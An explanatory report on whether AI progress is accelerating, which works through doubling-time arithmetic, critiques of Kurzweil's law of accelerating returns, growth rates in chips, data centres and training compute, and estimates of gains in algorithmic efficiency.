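# Is AI progress accelerating? Measuring growth in computing power, algorithms, data and impact

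## Levels, growth rates and acceleration

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing programs, translating or proving theorems. Most current systems are built on models, which are large mathematical functions. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, over weeks or months of calculation, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Models have improved fast, and people who follow the field often say that the pace is doubling. That phrase has at least three meanings, and growth that fits one of them may not be accelerating at all. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which part of the process someone measures.

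### From inputs to effects

Three inputs go into a model: compute, data and algorithms. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a computer performs, here usually to train or run an AI model. Analysts count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. According to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), training the Perceptron Mark I took about 700,000 operations, and training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁵. The Perceptron was a 1957 neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, and GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of them into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

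Data are the examples a model learns from, which for language models are mostly text. Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into a trained model. *Algorithmic efficiency* means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency include the effect of better data, because cleaner examples also reduce the compute needed.

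*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines its growth between an older model and a better, newer one as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for a given result, effective compute rose fourfold.

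Inputs produce capability, meaning what a model can do. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have invented some. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* or ECI. METR uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Charts of either measure tend to show only the *frontier*, the best value any model or system has reached by a given date, and leave out weaker models released around the same time.

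A capable model changes nothing outside the laboratory until people use it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention to widespread use, and the *adoption lag* is the time from its invention until it reaches a stated level of use. The lag varies a great deal by place. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%. The chain ends with the effects of use, including those on revenue, economic output and jobs.

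Each link in the chain grows at its own rate, and a doubling in one need not double the next. Barkley Rosser, commenting at Econlib (2005), argued of technology in general that patent counts may well show the rate of innovation doubling, but if research has decreasing returns, productivity growth need not double too. Later links also affect earlier ones. Revenue pays for more chips, and AI systems can help researchers build the next systems.

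### Converting growth rates into doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate follows the formula

y = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

where y₀ is the starting level, t the time elapsed and T the *doubling time*. After one period of length T the level is twice what it was, and after two periods four times. Published figures often give a yearly growth factor g instead ("5× a year"). To get from one to the other, set t to 12 months. The level has then grown by the factor g = 2^(12/T), and taking logarithms of both sides gives

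T = 12 · ln 2 / ln g months.

The numerator of that fraction is always 8.318, so the conversion is a single division. The examples below use three growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*: 5× for the training compute of frontier language models, 2.5× for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and 1.49× for chip performance per dollar.

| Yearly growth factor g | ln g | Doubling time (8.318 / ln g) | Orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ g) |
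|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.609 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.916 | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 1.49 | 0.399 | 20.9 months | 0.17 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Something that grows 5× a year doubles about every five months, because fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings and twelve months divided by 2.3 is about five. An easy mistake is to divide twelve months by the growth factor itself, which gives 2.4 months.

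When two sources of growth combine, their growth factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× (an invented figure). Effective compute then grows 15× a year and doubles about every three months.

### Three meanings of "the pace is doubling"

The phrase may mean steady doubling, where the level doubles at a fixed interval; a single speed-up, where the growth rate has doubled once; or a repeated speed-up, where the growth rate keeps doubling. The numbers below are invented, and each series starts at 1.

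| Meaning | Doublings per year | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1 throughout | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Single speed-up | 1, then 2 from year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Repeated speed-up | 1, then twice as many every two years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

*Acceleration* is a rise in the growth rate itself, measured on a stated scale. On the scale used here, doublings per year, the single and the repeated speed-up both count as acceleration, but steady doubling does not. Steady doubling can still feel like acceleration because, when a series doubles every year, each year adds as much as all previous years combined, so the latest year always looks extraordinary. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same series is a straight line.

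A level can keep doubling even while its growth slows. For example, the yearly growth factor in Epoch AI's figure for quarterly chip sales fell from roughly 6 in 2023 to 2.5, so the doubling time rose from under five months to about nine.

"Twice the growth rate" can mean either twice the percentage growth or half the doubling time. A series that doubles every year grows by 100% a year. Raising that to 200% makes the series triple each year, while cutting the doubling time to six months makes it quadruple. The two meanings nearly agree when growth is slow, but not at the rates common in AI. The table halves the doubling time, which is more convenient because it makes the line on a logarithmic chart twice as steep.

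The distinction also matters for forecasts. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Even without acceleration, any quantity that kept doubling every few months would change by a very large amount by then.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

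Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the best-known claim that progress keeps speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the overall rate of technical progress, which he called the "paradigm shift rate", was doubling about every decade, and that this acceleration was itself growing exponentially. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

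That total can be reproduced by assuming that the amount of progress made per year doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the pace of 2000, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the last, the sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. A smooth curve in place of steps gives a little under 15,000. Yearly progress also doubles every decade when the level itself does, so steady doubling is enough to produce the famous number. A repeated speed-up requires either a *percentage* growth rate that doubles or a doubling interval that shrinks. A commenter at Econlib raised this distinction in a discussion of Kurzweil's views on labour productivity, pointing out that growth at a fixed rate would already be exponential, yet Kurzweil had the rate itself doubling each decade.

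Kurzweil does make the stronger claim for computing hardware, and he supports it with data. From 49 calculators and computers, he found that speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this pattern to feedback: knowledge of how to build computers determines their power, and computing adds to knowledge in proportion to its amount. This feedback alone produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge rises with it, producing what he called a double exponential. His simplified formula gives slower growth than that, because its exponent contains the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not exponentially. The argument also assumes that a unit of computing always adds the same amount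 of knowledge, however much is already known. Decreasing returns of the kind Rosser described would weaken the feedback.

The curve Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines makes the claim testable. It puts calculations per second per $1,000, in year Y, at

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so it doubles about every 57 years, compared with every decade in Kurzweil's estimate for progress in general. Extended to the years from 2023 to 2026, the curve implies that performance per dollar should be growing by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2 a year. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is 1.49 a year, about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because Kurzweil plotted whole computers, while Epoch AI tracks spending on one class of chip over a short period. Taken at face value, it suggests that growth remained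 exponential but stopped accelerating.

His broader claim, about technology as a whole, rests on a series of milestones separated by ever shorter gaps. The essay's list runs from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms some 500 million years ago) and the wheel to the World Wide Web. The main objection is that the gaps may reflect the choice of events. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had heard Kurzweil present such charts, raised it early, asking in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves". He observed that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions and show with equal rigour that space exploration was winding down.

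A fuller version came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the milestones that Kurzweil charted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes merging 302 events from fifteen lists into 28 milestones. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a shorter gap means a larger change by definition, so the result depends on which events the lists contain. Modis says that one list reached him without dates and he supplied them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some of the material came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

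His deeper worry is that memory alone would be enough to produce the exponential pattern, because people know recent events better than remote ones, and fewer of the remote ones still stand out. If someone names one great event for each factor of ten in age, from a billion years ago to a hundred million, ten million and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps between events shrink tenfold at every step. A person making this list in 1500 would see the same pattern as one making it in 2000, and each would find that history accelerated towards their own lifetime.

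Attempts to extend the chart forward support this. The journalist Kevin Drum did so in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity, Kurzweil's name for the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow, should already have been arriving, rather than forty years later. Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes cannot validly be extended, and repeated the point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He is right, but this also means that the chart cannot support any forecast, so forecasts must rest on series plotted against ordinary calendar time, such as the one for computing. Modis also made a forecast, using an exponential fit to his milestones. It predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022, a schedule that no choice of candidate milestones could match.

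### Questions to put to a doubling claim

A claim that AI progress has doubled should specify which input or outcome doubled and whether the figure is a stock or a flow. Chips sold per quarter are a flow, while the total computing power in operation is a stock, and the two can grow at different rates for years. Doubling training compute also doesn't double anything a user would notice.

Whether a series accelerates can depend on its unit, so a claim of acceleration needs to state the unit. It makes sense to say that operations, dollars or hours doubled because they have a true zero, which index points lack. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On the index, this is a single speed-up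 from one straight line to a steeper one. If every ten points corresponded to a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can handle, the same straight lines would be exponential curves when measured in hours.

A short period of data can hide both a coming speed-up and a coming slowdown. The three series in the table of invented numbers are identical up to year 2, so those points alone can't distinguish them. Modis calculates that an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, falls clearly below the matching exponential only after it has covered about 13% of the way to its ceiling. The choice of start and end dates also affects the measured growth rate when gains come in bursts, as they do with each new generation of chips.

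Whether growth looks fast also depends on the baseline. Growth in chip sales looks slow compared with 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT was under way, and very fast compared with almost any other industry. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes at length METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. That finding at least states its measure and baseline. It compares the rate at which benchmark scores have risen since October 2025, in points on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with the rate before that month.

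## Measuring growth in chips and computing power

Compute is the easiest of the three inputs to count. Chip makers report their revenue, satellite images show data centres being built, and some developers publish the size of their training runs. But compute has no single growth rate, because "computing power" can mean at least six different quantities. Their recent growth ranges from about 50% a year to fivefold a year.

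### Six quantities and their growth rates

The rates below come from Epoch AI, except the one for a single chip, which is worked out from two of its data points.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time | Period | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of one leading chip | 1.8× | 14 months | 2016 to 2025 | – |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 1.49× | 21 months | 2023 to 2025 | 1.36–1.66× |
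| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | – |
| Total stock of computing power | about 3× | about 8 months | 2025 | – |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | 2.3–5.1× |
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 | 4–6× |

The ranges for performance per dollar and for training runs are 90% confidence intervals. For data centres, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied each site's size and opening date within their margins of error. It calls the result illustrative.

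The performance of a single chip measures progress in engineering. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, with the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, performance grew 1.8× a year per chip and 1.49× a year per dollar. The growth per dollar matches the rate since 2023, so this comparison, though rough because it uses only two chips, gives no sign that performance per dollar has been growing faster lately. Neither figure measures how many chips were bought.

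Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. To add up different kinds of chips, it divides the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's peak. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low precision that major laboratories now use for much of their work.) Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. Makers don't consistently disclose unit sales, so the estimates rest on revenue, prices and press reports, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Chips may also sit unused after they are sold until a building and a power supply are ready.

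The performance a user gets depends on memory, networking and software as well as the peak speed on a specification sheet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists among its limitations that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training.

The total stock is the sum of past sales, less the chips that owners have retired. By Epoch AI's count, chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled that year, while newly installed compute grew 2.7×. The stock grew faster because its growth rate lags behind that of sales. After a surge in sales, the older stock is still small compared with new sales, so the total keeps growing quickly for a while even as sales growth slows. These figures cover all users of AI chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic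 and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

The record for the largest data centre shows how much capacity one company is willing and able to build in one place. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 1.5 million by November 2026, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. The trend rests on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites at successive stages of expansion, and the record rises in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, then a return to trend when two very large sites open around the end of that year. Data from early 2027 alone would therefore show no growth. A site also differs from a training cluster, because an owner can divide one site among several jobs or link several sites for one.

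The compute used in a single training run is the measure most directly tied to the models. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI argued that it is more likely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It excludes the compute used for experiments and for running finished models. The largest publicly known run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which all the chips sold through 2025 could in principle perform in under four hours at their peak 8-bit speed. Because a run uses so little of what the stock of chips can do, training compute can grow faster than the stock for years by taking a larger share of it.

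### Jumps between chip generations

Performance per dollar looks like the steadiest of these series, and over three years it was anything but steady. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over 24 kinds of chip. Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, and prices are in constant dollars. The result is an average weighted by spending, so it barely moves while buyers keep ordering the same product. In the second quarter of 2024 the H100 and its close relative the H200 took about 70% of spending. By the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took about 79%. A dollar spent on the two main Blackwell chips bought 1.76 and 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent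 on an H100 at its 2025 price.

Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024. The jump from 23% to 91% occurred because one product line replaced another, and performance per dollar may go flat again until the next line arrives. The average over the whole period also depends on the method. A fitted line gives growth of 1.49× a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 1.4×.

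Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but prices Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin. If spending moved from Nvidia to chips that companies design for themselves, measured performance per dollar would rise even if the chips were no better.

### How a changed window turned 3.3× into 2.5×

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity from AI chips had been growing 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity had been growing about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The difference between these rates does not mean that growth slowed during 2026, and it is not explained by one figure describing the stock of capacity and the other the flow.

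Despite the word "total", the January analysis fitted its line to the quantity of chips sold each quarter, and the October figure also describes quarterly sales. The two fits differ mainly in their starting dates. The January fit starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 and quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. The October fit starts after that surge and also includes sales from 2026.

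The January data are enough to show the effect. Nvidia is the only maker they cover from the start of 2022, and its third-quarter sales totals are as follows.

| Third quarter of | Nvidia chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9× |

Over the three years, sales grew 32-fold, or 3.2× a year, which is close to the published 3.3×. But that average combines one exceptional year with two in which growth averaged 2.6× a year. Revenue followed the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware grew 3.4×, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year, and then 2.6×, to $102.3 billion.

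The January interval, 2.7× to 4.1×, doesn't contain the October figure. Such an interval assumes a constant growth rate and measures only the scatter around it, so it doesn't account for a rate that changed midway. The January data also include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, which adds a jump unrelated to growth. Epoch AI thought the effect was minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. But the table published with the analysis puts their share at about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, so the effect may have been larger.

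Sales growth has slowed from about 2.6 doublings a year in 2023 to 1.3 since. Nvidia's third-quarter sales still rose by half a million H100-equivalents in 2024 and by 1.5 million in 2025, and people who say the buildout is speeding up are probably noticing these larger increases.

It is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by the end of July 2026. Figures for a single quarter can also suggest faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put shipments of Google's TPU chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Nobody expects shipments to keep doubling every quarter, which would mean sixteenfold growth in a year.

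### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips a developer uses multiplied by how long they run and how fast each one is. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors, using models released from 2018 onwards that ranked among the ten largest at their release.

| Component | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
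| Length of training | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

Multiplied together, these three factors give growth of 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI finds when it measures training compute directly. The gap arises because different models lack different pieces of information, and for models with all three, the product grows 4.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Developers may also have been getting closer to their chips' peak speed, by perhaps 1.1× a year, but data on this are available for only 22 models.

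Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, nearly four-fifths on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has been rising 3.5× a year while compute has been rising 5×, so each year a dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. This is close to the separate estimate of 1.49× from chip sales.

Longer runs have a natural limit. A developer who starts training commits to the chips and algorithms of that day, and a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that algorithms improve 3× a year and performance per dollar 1.35×, as Epoch AI assumes, which makes 4.05× together. If a developer needs a model by a fixed date and starts T years earlier, the value of the run is proportional to

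T / 4.05^T

because a longer run performs more operations but starts with older means. This expression is largest at T = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, and 8.6 months is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest run worth doing. Training times at the frontier have been growing 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6× unless developers added chips faster.

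In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether growth in training compute had accelerated. For notable models since 2010, it compared a plain exponential with three alternatives: a curve whose growth rate changes once, one with a sudden jump in level, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising with the level. None fit reliably better than the plain exponential, which grew 4.1× a year, although Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. Among the ten largest models at any time, it found strong evidence that growth slowed, to about 4.2× a year after 2018.

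The computing power used to train language models grew faster, by 9.5× a year between 2017 and 2024, but much of this was catching up, because early language models were small compared with other AI systems. After they became the largest models of any kind, around the middle of 2020, their growth slowed to about 5× a year.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI made the best-known claim about AI hardware, that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. OpenAI estimated its compute at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of one-third. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against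 itself. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, 300,000 times as many as AlexNet's.

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, 65 months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that makes 19.1 doublings, a factor of about 570,000. The largest training run should then have taken

1.5 × 10²³ × 570,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The extrapolation is more than 4,000 times too high, though OpenAI had aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two or three. Using OpenAI's rounder figure of tenfold growth a year still gives a result about 2,000 times too high. The trend had already failed by May 2020, when GPT-3 was released as the largest model to date. Training it took 3 × 10²³ operations, only twice as many as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied more than 500 times as many.

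Part of the explanation is that the trend line ends at AlphaGo Zero, which makes it too steep. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games and generate its own training data. Epoch AI treats it and a sister program as outliers because including just these two makes growth look faster before them and slower afterwards.

The rest has to do with how developers got the extra compute. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Better methods for dividing the work among many chips then raised the limit again. Researchers were using more of the hardware that already existed, which was a one-time gain. Epoch AI offers a similar explanation, though without much confidence. It suggests that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the hardware available, but that going beyond about 10²² operations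 took large dedicated clusters, which developers had to pay for and build.

The cost of hardware limits how long such growth can continue. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. If performance per dollar improved 1.35× a year, a run 570,000 times larger that took no longer would have needed hardware worth roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion. OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were far away, but at a 3.4-month doubling time they were about five years away. OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past trends could not show how long it would last, but it thought the trend might continue for several more years.

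A slower growth rate matches GPT-4's training compute much better. Starting from GPT-3, Epoch AI finds that growth of 4× a year leads to 1 × 10²⁵ operations by GPT-4's release, and 5× a year leads to 3 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI already had GPT-4 in its data when it chose these rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have arrived at rates between about 3× and 7× a year, which give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

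### Money, power and building time

The limits that ended the earlier trend also apply to the present ones. If computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7× a year, or thirteenfold in five years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages put investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share. The pages also projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of the year. Further growth in spending would then depend on savings, lenders or investors.

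In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages. Its compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Both are growing much faster than the chip market, so the two companies are taking an increasing share of it.

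The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3× a year, slower than the 3.3× for computing capacity. The difference suggests that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4× a year, although the two records may belong to different sites. Epoch AI estimates that one large site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

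A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. At 5× a year, training compute grows 25-fold in that time, so a developer has to order capacity for models much larger than any it has tried. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this must slow growth, because investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking after each step that the results justify another. The steps are also taking longer. Developers once rented small amounts of compute, later bought chips by the tens of thousands, and now need new data centres and additional chip factories. Compute can grow 10× a year if a tenfold step takes one year, but only 3.2× a year if it takes two.

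The argument depends on companies waiting for results before they commit to the next step, and several don't seem to be waiting. Google and Meta already plan sites of 2 million to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents for late 2027 and early 2028. Epoch AI says in its own overview that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the argument, and what companies build in 2027 and 2028 should help to decide between the two.

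### Capacity for running models

Counting operations can also understate growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. These rates imply that each unit of 8-bit capacity did about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. Agentic inference means running a trained model that works through a task in many steps, often using other software. The model must handle long documents and records of its own earlier steps, so the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory matters as well as its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

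This is a real gain that H100-equivalents don't capture. But the figure covers a single year, and without a comparable one for the year before, it can't show whether capacity is growing faster than it used to. Demand seems to be growing faster than capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concluded that a shortage was likely near if trends continued, particularly for long agentic tasks. It expected frontier models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Developers can't train models on chips that are serving customers, so such a shortage could hold back the next generation of models.

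### Missing figures for the models of 2026

The data on training compute has a gap for the newest models. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest run had kept growing 5× a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. No public estimate shows whether anyone has trained a model on that scale, because the leading developers don't disclose such details. The 5× trend is therefore weak evidence about the newest models, and a slowdown or speed-up among them could go unnoticed for some time.

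Total computing capacity per developer is the nearest substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading companies. These combine research, training and inference, so they don't give the size of any single run, but they help to set bounds on it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, its largest run can grow 5× a year only if each run lasts longer or uses a larger share of the company's chips than the last, and neither can continue indefinitely.

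## Measuring gains from better algorithms

The largest language models use about five times more compute each year, and they also get more capability out of each unit of compute. Researchers infer this second improvement by comparing new models with older ones of equal capability, because they can't count it directly the way Epoch AI counts chips. Their central estimates range from about 2× to 20× a year, and most of the uncertainty intervals around those estimates are wider than that range.

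### A curve that moves to the left

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model several times, each time with more compute, and plots capability against compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie roughly on a rising line. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, so it moves the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-efficiency gain:

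gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs, at equal capability.

If the old method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a given capability and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5×. The developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations, or run the new method for the full 10²⁵ and reach a capability that would have taken the old method 5 × 10²⁵. That larger figure is the run's effective compute.

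A single number describes the gain only if the two lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain is larger at higher amounts of compute. Most published estimates assume parallel lines. They also include the effect of better data, which some researchers think accounts for most of the estimated gain.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed capability

The simpler way to estimate the gain is to choose a fixed level of capability and list the models that reach it in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that needed less compute than all earlier ones, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly rate. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency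 Doublings* (2026) uses their result, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months or 1.7× a year, as its historical baseline.

For language models the method gives faster but much less stable rates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. One of their thresholds is a score of 15%, after correction for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model had passed it by January 2023, using about 10²³·¹ operations. Among major developers, the smallest run to pass it used 10²¹·⁴, which is 50 times less. If that fall took all 26 months to March 2025, the rate is

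50^(12/26) ≈ 6× a year.

When small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold, or about 63× a year, so the choice of developers changes the estimate tenfold.

One likely reason for such extreme values is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes the gain look larger than it was.

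A few models can also determine the slope of the estimated trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Aaron Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 and got 30,000× a year at one capability level, but the median across levels was 16×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20×.

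### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit a formula relating compute, capability and release date, using every model for which all three are known. The main difficulty is that newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to tell from the data alone which of the two made them better.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to separate them. They give each model a capability score C, which combines many benchmarks and is an early form of the ECI, and assume that

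C = k · ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

They estimate k from families of models. Meta released each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, all trained in much the same way, so within a generation b stays constant and only compute varies. The slope of the score against ln F is therefore k. It averages 0.168 across three generations of four models each, so doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points, to the score.

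With k known, they can subtract the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score, which leaves b. It rose by 0.297 points a year. To achieve the same rise through compute alone, ln F would have to grow by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, so compute would have to grow by

e^1.77 ≈ 5.9× a year.

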